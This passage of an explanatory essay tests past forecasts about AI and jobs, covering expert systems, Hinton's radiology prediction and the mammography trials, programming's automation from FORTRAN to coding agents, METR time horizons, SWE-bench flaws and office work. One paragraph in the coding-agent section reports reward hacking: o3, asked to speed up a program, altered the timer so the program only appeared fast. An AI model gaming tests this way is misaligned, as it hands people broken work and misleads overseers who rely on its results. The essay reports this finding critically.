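Some computer scientists had expected disappointment. At a panel discussion in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who wrote R1) said older researchers feared that people expected too much of AI and that the result would be a "disaster." He urged them to prevent an "AI winter" by restraining themselves and educating the public. That year, an article in *Fortune* forecast that expert systems would improve on human experts only in a few very specialized tasks, and that a program that could pool several specialists' knowledge and surpass any doctor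 was "years and years away." The winter came in the late 1980s, when sales of specialized AI computers collapsed and many of the new companies failed.

### Why the rules became hard to maintain

Rules are easy to add to a small system, which was one of the method's main attractions. But R1 had grown to about 6,200 rules by 1987, and Digital had to change roughly half of them every year because its products kept changing. Elliot Soloway and colleagues, who studied the program that year, found that it still worked well but was becoming harder to change.

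Part of the difficulty is that any new rule may affect when an existing one applies, so the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of rules. A system of 500 rules has about 125,000 pairs, while one of 6,200 has about 19 million. Most pairs don't interact, but whoever changes a rule has to know which ones do.

The rules also left out the reasons behind them. One of MYCIN's rules, for example, advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Doctors know that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth, so they can decide to accept the stain if a child's life is in danger. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that spelling out such knowledge would make a system easier to understand and modify.

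*Major Lessons from This Work* makes the related criticism that MYCIN stored definitions, causes, statistical patterns and rules of thumb in the same form, so the program did not distinguish facts that are true everywhere from those that held only at Stanford's hospital. A programmer adapting the system for use elsewhere had to work out which were which. The chapter recommends this kind of system for narrow problems with a limited vocabulary, in which experts choose among known answers. Canada's METEO program, which translated weather bulletins by rule, handled a similarly narrow problem.

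### Hinton's forecast

Reading an X-ray is much harder to put into rules. A radiologist can recognize a small tumor without being able to say exactly which shades of gray distinguish it from healthy tissue. Pink had listed radiologists as typical analytic professionals, but this part of their work is pattern recognition, which Shannon had found unusually difficult for computers in 1961. By the 2010s, neural networks could learn to do it from labeled images.

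In the autumn of 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who had helped develop these networks, told a conference in Toronto that radiologists were like the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "just completely obvious that within five years" deep learning, the use of large neural networks, would do better than radiologists because it would be able to get much more experience. He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

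The forecast gives a level of performance and two dates, the autumn of 2021 and the autumn of 2026, but the task is less clear. To "do better than radiologists" could mean reading images more accurately or doing the whole job better. His advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if he meant the whole job, or if reading images is most of it.

### What the trials found

Breast cancer screening is the best test of image reading. Radiologists examine many very similar pictures, nearly all normal, and researchers can later find out which women had cancer. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram independently.

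The ScreenTrustCAD study, led by Karin Dembrower, compared such pairs with AI on the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm, taken between April 2021 and June 2022. AI alone led to the detection of 246 cancers, two radiologists 250, and one radiologist with AI 261. People discussed every suspicious case before calling a woman back, so they made the final decision even when AI alone had read the images. Still, for this one kind of image, AI roughly matched two radiologists at about Hinton's earlier date.

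MASAI, a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, provides stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned the women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

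Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 with standard reading, in groups of about 53,000 women each. False alarms were almost equally common, at 1.5 percent with AI and 1.4 percent without. Radiologists made 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group, 61,248 compared with 109,692.

Finding more cancers is not always an advantage, since some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, the ones that come to light between one screening and the next, which include tumors that the radiologists missed. The final results, which appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. The share of all cancers that screening caught was:

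- with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5 percent
- without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8 percent

The difference in interval cancers was small enough to be due to chance, so the trial showed that the new method was no worse on that measure, but not that it was better. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the benefit came from combining radiologist and machine, and the trial did not test one against the other.

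PRAIM, a German study, suggests that the benefit carries over to ordinary practice. Among 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.7 without it. This evidence is weaker than MASAI's because the radiologists chose when to use the system, although the researchers tried to correct for that.

Mammography is a favorable case for computers. Most radiologists also read CT scans, MRI scans and X-rays of every part of the body, and may have to recognize thousands of conditions, many of them rare. In a September 2025 test called *Radiology's Last Exam*, specialists diagnosed 83 percent of 50 difficult cases correctly, trainees 45 percent and GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, 30 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51 percent two months later. Models have improved a great deal since, so these scores are a poor guide to what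 the best ones can do now, but they show that computers did not read images in general as well as Hinton had described by 2021, or for several years after.

### The radiologists are still there

Hospitals have adopted AI for radiology more than for any other branch of medicine. About three-quarters of the 1,200 or so AI devices that American regulators had listed by mid-2025 were for radiology. Yet demand for radiologists rose. According to *The New York Times*, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2016. It was also using more than 250 AI models. Deena Mousa, writing in *Works in Progress* that September, reported that American radiology training programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, that vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000 a year. In Britain,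 the Royal College of Radiologists estimated from its 2024 census that the country had 29 percent fewer radiologists than it needed.

One reason is that interpreting images takes up less of the job than outsiders think. Mousa cites a study of Canadian hospitals in which radiologists spent about 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They also decide which scan a patient needs, supervise examinations, carry out procedures and discuss findings with other doctors.

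If AI cut all image reading by 44 percent, as it did in MASAI, it would free about 16 percent of a radiologist's working time (0.44 × 0.36). If the amount of work grew by 4 percent a year, for example because the population was aging and doctors were ordering more scans, a hospital would need as many radiologists as before within five years.

Most approved systems also look for only one or a few conditions, and may do worse at a hospital whose scanners or patients differ from those in the training data. Somebody has to check for everything else and answer for mistakes. These obstacles to MYCIN's use in the 1970s remain, although AI programs can now read the images directly, without a doctor typing in the findings.

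Radiologists also don't always make good use of the advice they get. In a 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal, an economist at MIT, and colleagues gave radiologists an AI system's predictions for chest X-rays. The system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. The Swedish trial suggests that hospitals can avoid this problem by using the AI score to decide how many people should read an image.

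### What Hinton got right

Hinton described a different future for radiologists in 2017, when he told *The New Yorker* that they would move from perceptual work that "a highly trained pigeon" could probably do to more cognitive work. In May 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He wrote that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists together to do most image interpretation within a few years.

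This defense is reasonable for image analysis. As Hinton expected, the networks improved by learning from far more images than any person could see in a career. Within about five years they matched radiologists at reading mammograms, which many doctors in 2016 would have doubted they could do, and they may yet match them on most other images.

The defense doesn't cover his advice on training, the only part of the forecast that anyone could act on. An American doctor needs about five years after medical school to become a radiologist, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, the classes finishing from 2022 to 2026 would be missing. At roughly 1,000 a year, that is about 5,000 people, equal to more than one in eight of the roughly 37,500 radiologists who treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. Hospitals already can't fill their vacancies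 without that loss.

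## Programming: the occupation repeatedly said to be ending

Programmers have been told since 1954, when hardly anyone had the job, that machines would soon take over their work. In November of that year, an IBM team led by John Backus described its plan for FORTRAN, a language in which people would write calculations almost as they write algebra. The team expected FORTRAN to "virtually eliminate coding and debugging."

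Programming looks like an ideal left-brain task, since a computer follows a program's instructions in order and exactly as written. Pink listed "basic computer coding" among the jobs that follow rules closely enough to move to cheaper workers abroad. Of all office jobs, programming should have been the one at which computers were most likely to outperform people.

### Four forecasts and their wording

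In a 1960 essay about whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985, Herbert Simon wrote that he expected computers increasingly to program themselves. He thought the programming occupation was far more likely to become "extinct" than "all powerful." He was responding to a fear at the time that the few people who understood computers would end up running the companies that bought them. *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (Ensmenger, 2003) shows how common that fear became among middle managers in the 1960s, who called programmers "prima donnas" and "the new theocracy."

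Simon was therefore comparing two unlikely outcomes, and he gave no separate date for the occupation's extinction. But his essay also made a bolder prediction, which Langlois (2002) quotes in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*: in "much less than twenty-five years", machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organization. Programming is one of those functions, so 1985 is a fair deadline for machines to be able to do it, though not for the job to disappear.

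The consultant James Martin argued in *Application development without programmers* (1982) that there were too few programmers to go around. Computers had become cheaper than people, and there were so many of them that most would have to work "at least in part without programmers," according to the preface, which Willison reproduces in a blog post with the same title. Martin expected new languages to help by letting users describe the result they wanted and leave the steps to the machine. *'Programming' by End Users*, published in the trade periodical EDP Analyzer in 1981, had already found companies buying systems that let staff produce their own reports, and sometimes whole applications, because programmers were in short supply.

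Martin was largely right about the users, although much of the software they adopted was spreadsheet software. *Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers* (Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers, 2005) projected that by 2012 about 55 million Americans would use spreadsheets or databases at work, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers. But the number of professional programmers had grown too.

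The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, whom Pink quotes, made a smaller claim, describing a trend without setting an end point. Vinge said that anybody with routine skills could once get a programming job, but "the routine functions are increasingly being turned over to machines." Pink concluded that engineers would have to rely "more on creativity than competence," and he expected people who could design entire systems to keep their work.

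Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, it might be writing "essentially all of the code." People who repeat the forecast often leave out what he said next, which was that a programmer would still have to specify what the software was for and make the main design decisions, and that AI would eventually take over those tasks too.

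### Why compilers didn't end the job

The first computers accepted only numbered instructions for tiny operations. To set X to (A + B) × C, a programmer had to write separate instructions to load A, add B, multiply by C and store the answer, and keep track of where each number was in the machine's memory. In FORTRAN, the programmer wrote the formula on one line, and a program called a compiler translated it into those instructions. IBM estimated that this cut the number of statements programmers had to write to about a twentieth.

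Compilers did eliminate most of what people meant by coding in 1954. In the late 1940s Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann, drawing on their experience with ENIAC, set out a scheme in which a scientist planned the calculation and a low-status "coder" turned the plan into machine form. At ENIAC the coders were nearly all women. In practice, according to Ensmenger, the coders kept finding gaps in the plans and had to go back to the mathematics to fill them, and some scientists eventually left them the entire job. By the end of the 1950s most companies had stopped distinguishing coders from programmers.

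Willis Ware, an industry analyst, explained in 1965 why better languages had not made programmers unnecessary. He thought most of the difficulty was in deciding exactly what the machine should do, and that no language could shorten that thinking. He estimated that analyzing and defining the problem took at least half of the working hours on a project. If so, a compiler that eliminated the rest of the work could at most double a programmer's output.

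Whether that costs jobs depends on demand:

total hours of work = number of programs × hours per program

If each program takes half as long to write, employment falls unless customers want at least twice as many programs. In the 1960s they wanted many more. Ensmenger writes that memory and processor speed each grew about tenfold in the first half of the decade, so companies could use computers for jobs that had been too big or too expensive. The United States had no programmers in 1945 and at least 100,000 in 1967, when the industry said it needed 50,000 more immediately.

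Automating other occupations also created work for programmers. Langlois gives the example of telephone exchanges, where automatic switches replaced human operators, and technicians and later programmers had to maintain the switches.

Ensmenger and Aspray's *Software as Labor Process* traces the shortage of programmers from a 1954 conference to the 1990s. The System Development Corporation, which wrote software for American air defense, trained 7,000 programmers and systems analysts between 1956 and 1961 and had trouble keeping them. Firms in New York even gave programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison and promised them permanent jobs on release. Many managers would have been glad to need fewer programmers. IBM advertised its language PL/1 with a beginner called Susie Meyer, who could supposedly program in it without any experience. In 1977 the labor historian Philip Kraft still thought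 that employers were making "elaborate efforts" to eliminate programmers gradually, or at least to get by with less skilled ones.

Simon came to a view close to Ware's. A year after the date he had chosen for his automated corporation, Simon (1986) observed in *Whether Software Engineering Needs to be Artificially Intelligent* that compilers do not turn unstructured situations into structured ones. He thought software engineers would have to join forces with AI researchers or reinvent AI for themselves.

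Vinge's narrower claim has held up best. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts "computer programmers," who mainly write code to other people's specifications, separately from software developers, who also design the software. In 2024 the US had about 121,000 programmers and 1.9 million developers and testers. The bureau expects the number of programmers to shrink by 6 percent over ten years and the number of developers and testers to grow by 15 percent. Some of the gap comes from employers changing job titles, but people who only turn specifications into code are now a small minority, as Pink's article would suggest.

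### How a coding agent works

Unlike a compiler, which needs exact instructions, a coding agent can start from a complaint in ordinary English. It consists of a large language model and a program that lets the model read files, change them and run commands. The program returns the results to the model, which then chooses the next step.

Suppose an online shop promises free shipping on orders of $50 or more, and a customer who spent exactly $50 had to pay for it. An agent given this complaint might work as follows:

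1. Plan: it searches the shop's code for "shipping" and finds a rule that waives the charge if the total is greater than 50.
2. Test: it writes a short program that places a $50 order and checks that shipping is free. The check fails, which confirms the cause.
3. Edit: it changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to."
4. Run: it runs the new test along with all the shop's existing ones. The new test passes, but an old one fails, because a gift-card discount uses the same rule and should start only above $50.
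5. Repair: it gives the discount its own rule and runs everything again.

The model in this loop does not have to be right the first time. If an agent solves a type of problem in 30 percent of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>8</sup>, or about 94 percent. Tests can then identify a successful attempt without a person reading all eight.

The same property makes programming unusually well suited to training models. Developers can give a model thousands of problems that come with tests, let it try each one many times, and adjust the network to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Because a computer grades the attempts, this training costs little and can continue almost indefinitely. Formal proofs in Lean can also be graded automatically, but a person has to judge whether a translation reads well.

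But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and a model rewarded for passing them can learn to do so without doing the task properly. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported a case in which OpenAI's model o3, asked to make a program run faster, altered the timer so that the program always appeared fast. A programmer who relies entirely on the tests will miss changes like this.

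### Time horizons

METR also publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do, the time horizon. METR times people with relevant skills on a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes successfully half the time.

The value comes from a curve fitted to all the agent's results. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, the curve was close to this simple formula, where *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the horizon:

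chance of success = h / (h + t)

Its horizon was about an hour. The formula gives it an 80 percent chance on a task that takes a person 15 minutes, 50 percent on a one-hour task and 20 percent on a four-hour task. An employer who needs the agent to succeed four times in five could therefore use it only for tasks of up to about 15 minutes.

| Model | Release or evaluation | 50 percent time horizon |
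|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every 196 days since 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months, using METR's stricter 80 percent horizon. The difference matters to anyone extending the trend, because the horizon would grow 17-fold in a year at the 89-day rate and 8-fold at the four-month rate.

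The latest values are unreliable because agents now solve almost all the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set would take a person eight hours or more, so the fitted curve depends on a few long tasks, and one more success or failure can change it a lot. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 6 to 98. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the last row of the table shows only that the model exceeded what the test could measure.

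A long horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for that many hours. METR usually timed people who were new to the code. When it compared such newcomers with a project's regular maintainers, the newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. The tasks are also tidier than most office work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. These objections don't explain away the growth, because METR measured it on much the same kinds of task throughout. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected machines to write good code for simple algorithms by about 2024, and agents were well past that by then.

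### What was wrong with SWE-bench Verified

For two years AI companies mostly advertised a different number, the score on SWE-bench Verified. It consists of 500 real problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the report and the project's code as it was at the time, and has to produce a change that passes tests it hasn't seen, including tests that check whether everything else still works.

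When the original SWE-bench came out in October 2023, the best model solved about 2 percent of it. By the end of 2025, the leading models were solving around 80 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that human programmers had screened for fairness.

The screening had missed many faulty problems. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had organized it, published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4 percent), or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions, for example by demanding a detail that the report never mentioned. An agent that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would have scored about 84 percent, so the leaders were already close to the highest meaningful score.

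OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This raises scores while the bad tests lower them, both by unknown amounts. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability, and in September 2026 Epoch AI rated it "Flawed."

Code can pass even a sound test and still fall short of what a software team needs. METR asked maintainers of some of the projects to review agents' solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests, and reported in March 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

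### How much of the code AI writes

Google and Anthropic have both published figures for the share of their code that AI writes. The figures are self-reported, and both companies sell AI coding tools.

Google told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed. A year later it put the share at nearly half. But Google's own engineers had already published a figure of 50 percent in June 2024, so the company could evidently choose between very different numbers for the same year's work. The engineers divided the number of characters accepted from AI suggestions by the total number of accepted and typed characters, excluding pasted text.

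Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's products and systems in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Even if the exact figure is too high, counting errors could hardly explain such a large rise in 15 months.

Anthropic's programmers are unusually keen users with early access to the best models, so the company is a poor guide to programmers elsewhere. Simone Daniotti and colleagues, who had no commercial interest in the result, trained a program to recognize AI-written code and ran it on public projects. They estimated that AI wrote about 30 percent of the Python functions that American programmers contributed at the end of 2024, though such detectors make mistakes.

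### More code, and somewhat more software

The share of code written by AI does not show how much time AI saves. METR measured the effect on time in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, but they had taken 19 percent longer with AI than without it.

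METR's result applied to experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, who lost time writing prompts, waiting for output and correcting it. Earlier experiments with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company found that access to an AI assistant increased the number of tasks they completed by about 26 percent, with larger gains for less experienced people. The most durable finding of METR's trial is probably that the programmers misjudged how the tools affected their speed, since much of the other evidence on AI and productivity comes from asking people.

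METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published an update in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the first study now finished about 18 percent faster with AI, with a range from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. Newly recruited programmers finished about 4 percent faster, with a range from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower. METR considered these figures weak and probably too low because the trial was missing many of the tasks on which AI helped most. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

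Faster work by individual programmers still hasn't produced an equal increase in finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent. Releases, the versions of a program that developers publish, rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 times the activity for 1.3 times the releases).

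Ware's argument from 1965 probably accounts for much of this. When writing code takes less effort, the remaining work is deciding what to build, reviewing changes and fitting them together, and a large increase in new code adds to some of that work. When code is easier to write, people are also tempted to write programs they would previously have considered not worth the trouble. An optimist could reply that organizations need time to rearrange their work around a new tool, as factories did with electric motors. Both explanations may be true, and the release figures are not enough to separate them.

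By the same equation as before, if releases are up 30 percent, total hours of programming still fall once each release takes more than about 23 percent less human time (1 − 1/1.3). Agents can save that much time while still being far from perfect. If demand for software grows no faster than this, it will not protect programmers' jobs as it did when compilers arrived. Agents are also taking on some of the analysis that compilers left to programmers. There is already some sign of harm to entry-level programmers, since employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen behind that of their peers, but the occupation as a whole has not collapsed.

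### Scoring Amodei's forecast

On a strict reading, "the code" means all the new code that people and machines write, and Amodei's deadlines were 10 September 2025 for AI to write 90 percent of it and March 2026 for essentially all of it. The forecast failed on both dates. A month after the first deadline, AI was writing nearly half of the code at Google, one of the world's heaviest users of AI. After the second, Anthropic itself claimed only "over 80 percent."

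A looser reading counts only the companies and teams that had gone furthest with AI. Amodei defended the forecast this way in October 2025, when he said that the 90 percent figure was already true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. It may well have been true of particular teams. If he meant all of Anthropic's merged code, though, his claim is hard to reconcile with the lower figure the company gave the following May. On this looser reading, the fairest verdict is that he was right about the direction but early, by perhaps a year for his own company and by longer for everyone else, compared with thirty years for Simon's chess forecast.

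Both readings rely on Amodei's measure, the share of code written by AI, which is the weakest part of his forecast. If FORTRAN let people write one statement where they had needed twenty, then by the same kind of count a machine was already writing 95 percent of the code in 1957, yet the number of programmers kept rising for decades. Amodei gave dates only for when AI would write the code, but forecasting what happens to programmers would require predicting how much of the deciding and checking AI takes over, and how much more software people will pay for once it does.

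## Law, accounting and office work: Pink's forecast after twenty years

Pink opened his article with tax attorneys, radiologists, financial analysts and software engineers, examples of what the management writer Peter Drucker called knowledge workers. He argued that Asia, automation and abundance were eroding their position.

Pink used "Asia" to mean outsourcing. Fiber-optic cable had made it almost free to send office work abroad, and accountants in India were already preparing American tax returns. The United States had so far lost less than 1 percent of its jobs this way. Pink thought people exaggerated outsourcing in the short term and underestimated it in the long term.

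Pink used "automation" to mean software that did professional work for a fraction of the usual price. One website offered an uncontested divorce for $249, less than a tenth of what a lawyer charged. Another sold fill-in-the-blank wills and contracts, so a customer could draft a contract and pay a lawyer for one hour to check it instead of ten hours to write it. If a $500-a-month accountant in India didn't take an American accountant's job, Pink wrote, the tax program TurboTax would.

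Pink argued that abundance had changed what customers wanted, and he expected them to pay for beauty and meaning as well as function. The United States had more cars than licensed drivers, and Americans spent $17 billion a year storing things that didn't fit in their homes. His evidence for the change in demand included designer toilet brushes and a $2 billion candle market.

Outsourcing and automation threaten many of the same jobs, because instructions clear enough for a stranger overseas to follow are often clear enough to turn into software. Pink argued that any job is at risk if someone can reduce it to a set of rules. He said basic coding, accounting, legal research and financial analysis were already moving abroad.

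Pink still expected opportunities in these professions, for accountants who helped clients plan their lives and for bankers who were good at making deals. Analytic thinking was still indispensable, he wrote, but "it's no longer enough." In the CBS News interview *Daniel Pink*, he said that functions within a job become cheap more often than the whole job does. Somebody in India could check the sums on a basic tax return, but finding the best strategy for a family with complicated finances was harder to outsource.

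This qualification makes the forecast more believable but harder to score, because almost any profession that survives in a changed form will fit it. A fair test is whether jobs made up mostly of routine work have shrunk, and whether analytic skill alone earns less than it did.

Some readers doubted that the economy was changing as fast as Pink said. Bauerlein, in *Creativity Rising*, pointed out that the retailer Target hired a few star designers, not thousands of ordinary ones, and that most people still needed to learn grammar and long division. He also predicted that Pink's book would be forgotten within ten years, like many earlier visions of the future, but people were still quoting it well after that.

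### Simon and comparative advantage

Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years sounded much more extreme than Pink's. But Muehlhauser quotes the forecast with its original context, in which Simon used comparative advantage to work out which jobs people would keep.

Suppose a machine can check 100 invoices in an hour or settle two disputes with customers. A clerk can check five invoices in an hour or settle one dispute. The machine is better at both tasks. If the firm has one of each and must settle one dispute in the next hour, it has two choices:

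- The clerk settles the dispute and the machine checks 100 invoices.
- The machine settles the dispute in half an hour and checks 50 invoices in the rest, while the clerk checks five, for a total of 55.

The firm does better by giving the dispute to the clerk, even though the machine could settle it twice as fast. Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, made a similar point about people. In a passage that Langlois quotes, he warned of the loss from having an accomplished mathematician do the simplest arithmetic.

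The argument depends on machine time being scarce. If the firm can rent a second machine for $4 an hour, and it settles two disputes in that time, nobody will pay the clerk more than $2 per dispute. Comparative advantage implies that people will have useful work, but not that it will pay enough to live on.

Simon thought people would keep their greatest advantage in flexible, general-purpose problem solving, in using their senses and hands, and in walking to wherever these abilities were needed. He expected office workers to spend somewhat less time on day-to-day work and somewhat more on maintaining the system that did it.

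Langlois, writing in 2002, thought the 1960 predictions had held up remarkably well. They had on the division of labor but not on the date, since no machine in 1980 could do more than a small part of human work. Langlois also argued that it would continue to make economic sense to build machines that did one thing brilliantly and nothing else. This argument has held up poorly, because a company that trains a large language model can spread the cost over lawyers, translators and programmers, which has made general-purpose models one of the cheapest ways to automate a task.

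### The task model

Two years before Pink's book, economists put this reasoning into a form they could measure. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane treat each job as a bundle of tasks and ask which of these a computer can do. They name Simon's 1960 essay as the earliest treatment of this question they know.

In the model, a task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, whether or not people find it easy or boring. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled check were ordinary chores for most adults, but they counted as nonroutine because nobody in 2003 could write down rules for them. The model also separates mental work from manual work.

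| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | keeping records, calculating, repetitive customer service; computers replace people | diagnosing illness, legal writing, selling, managing; computers make people more productive |
| Manual | sorting, repetitive assembly; computers replace people | cleaning buildings, driving trucks; computers have little effect |

A single equation describes how the mental tasks combine to produce an industry's output, *Q*:

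Q = (L<sub>R</sub> + C)<sup>1−β</sup> × L<sub>N</sub><sup>β</sup>

L<sub>R</sub> is the routine work people do, C is the work computers do, and L<sub>N</sub> is the nonroutine work people do. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how much nonroutine work matters. Because L<sub>R</sub> and C are added together, an employer will not pay a person more for routine work than it costs to have a computer do it. When computing gets cheaper, the wage for routine work falls too. Nonroutine work becomes more valuable, because each hour of it is combined with more computing.

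In the model, if β is one half and the price of computing halves, the wage for routine work halves and the wage for nonroutine work doubles. People who are reasonably good at both then switch to nonroutine work. The economy uses more routine work, but computers do all of the additional work and some of what people used to do.

To test the model, Autor and colleagues needed to know what people did at work, not just their job titles. For decades, US Department of Labor examiners had visited workplaces to rate more than 12,000 narrowly defined occupations on 44 scales. One scale measured how much a job required workers to meet set limits, tolerances or standards, and the economists used it to measure routine mental work. They matched the ratings to census and survey records of American workers from 1960 to 1998 and ranked every job from 0 to 100 against the distribution of jobs in 1960.

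Between 1970 and 1998, the average worker's job moved down 8.7 points on the scale for routine mental work and 4.3 points on the scale for routine manual work. It moved up 6.8 points for analytic work and 11.5 points for managing and dealing with people. Routine mental work increased during the 1960s, before most offices had computers, and the later shifts were largest in the industries that computerized fastest.

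The evidence is good but indirect, because no one could compare two identical economies where computers became cheap in only one. Industries with more routine work in 1960 tended to use computers more by 1997, but this explained only about a tenth of the differences in computer use among 140 industries. Whether a job requires working to fixed standards is also only a rough measure of whether it involves following explicit rules.

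The pattern supports Pink's claim about routine work and shows that the change he described was already more than thirty years old. But the model's boundary between routine and nonroutine tasks depended on programmers having to write the rules. Autor and colleagues wrote that nonroutine mental tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and mentioned in a footnote that neural networks were under development. A task can be automated without written rules once a machine can learn it from examples.

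### What spreadsheets did to bookkeeping

The electronic spreadsheet is the clearest example of the task model. Before VisiCalc, the first successful one, went on sale in 1979, a company's annual budget was a large sheet of paper ruled into rows and columns. If the interest rate changed, somebody had to find, erase and recalculate every figure that depended on it. In a spreadsheet, a cell can hold a formula that refers to other cells, so changing the interest rate updates all those figures in seconds.

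In 2015 NPR's *Planet Money* compared official job numbers with those of 1980. The United States had about 400,000 fewer bookkeeping and accounting clerks, whose work was largely recording and adding up numbers, but about 600,000 more accountants. Managers who once asked for one budget could now ask what would happen if sales fell by 10 percent or rent went up, and they wanted someone who could interpret the answers.

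The economy also grew, tax law became more complicated, and companies bought accounting software that recorded transactions automatically, so spreadsheets were not the only cause. But the two occupations dealt with the same ledgers, and employment in them moved in opposite directions, as the task model predicts. Few clerks could move into the new jobs, since most accountants need a degree.

### The professions Pink named

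The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes job numbers that can be compared between 2004, just before Pink's book came out, and 2024. The 2004 pay figures are in 2024 dollars.

| Occupation | Jobs, 2004 | Jobs, 2024 | Change | Median pay, 2004 | Median pay, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 1,180,000 | 1,580,000 | +34% | $84,300 | $81,700 |
| Lawyers | 735,000 | 865,000 | +18% | $157,600 | $151,200 |
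| Paralegals | 224,000 | 376,000 | +68% | $65,000 | $61,000 |
| Financial analysts | 197,000 | 429,000 | more than doubled | $102,800 | $101,900 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 2,050,000 | 1,600,000 | about −20% | $47,400 | $49,200 |
| All occupations | 146 million | 170 million | +17% | $47,800 | $49,500 |

None of the four professions shrank. The number of lawyers grew about as fast as total employment, and the other three grew much faster, although the figure for financial analysts is inflated because the bureau widened the category. Paralegals fit Pink's rule least, because they do much of the legal research that he said was moving overseas. Only bookkeeping clerks, whose work was the most routine, lost jobs.

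Outsourcing harmed American employment less than people warned at the time. Nobody kept a reliable count of the jobs that moved, so Forrester's forecast for information technology is hard to check. But the country had more people in computer occupations in 2010 than in 2004, despite a severe recession in between. TurboTax and its competitors attracted tens of millions of users, yet in 2024 tax professionals still filed slightly more than half of all electronic individual returns.

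Data on pay fit Pink's forecast better. After inflation, the typical worker earned about 4 percent more in 2024 than in 2004, while median pay in the four professions fell by 1 to 6 percent. People who followed the advice of Pink's parents' generation and became accountants or lawyers still earned far more than most people, but their advantage had stopped growing.

Automation is only one possible reason. A fast-growing profession takes in many young people, which lowers its median pay, while higher minimum wages and a shortage of low-paid workers after the pandemic raised the median for everybody else. The figure for lawyers also excludes the self-employed. Bookkeeping clerks' pay rose slightly while their numbers fell, perhaps because software took over the simplest recording and the remaining jobs needed more skill.

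### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

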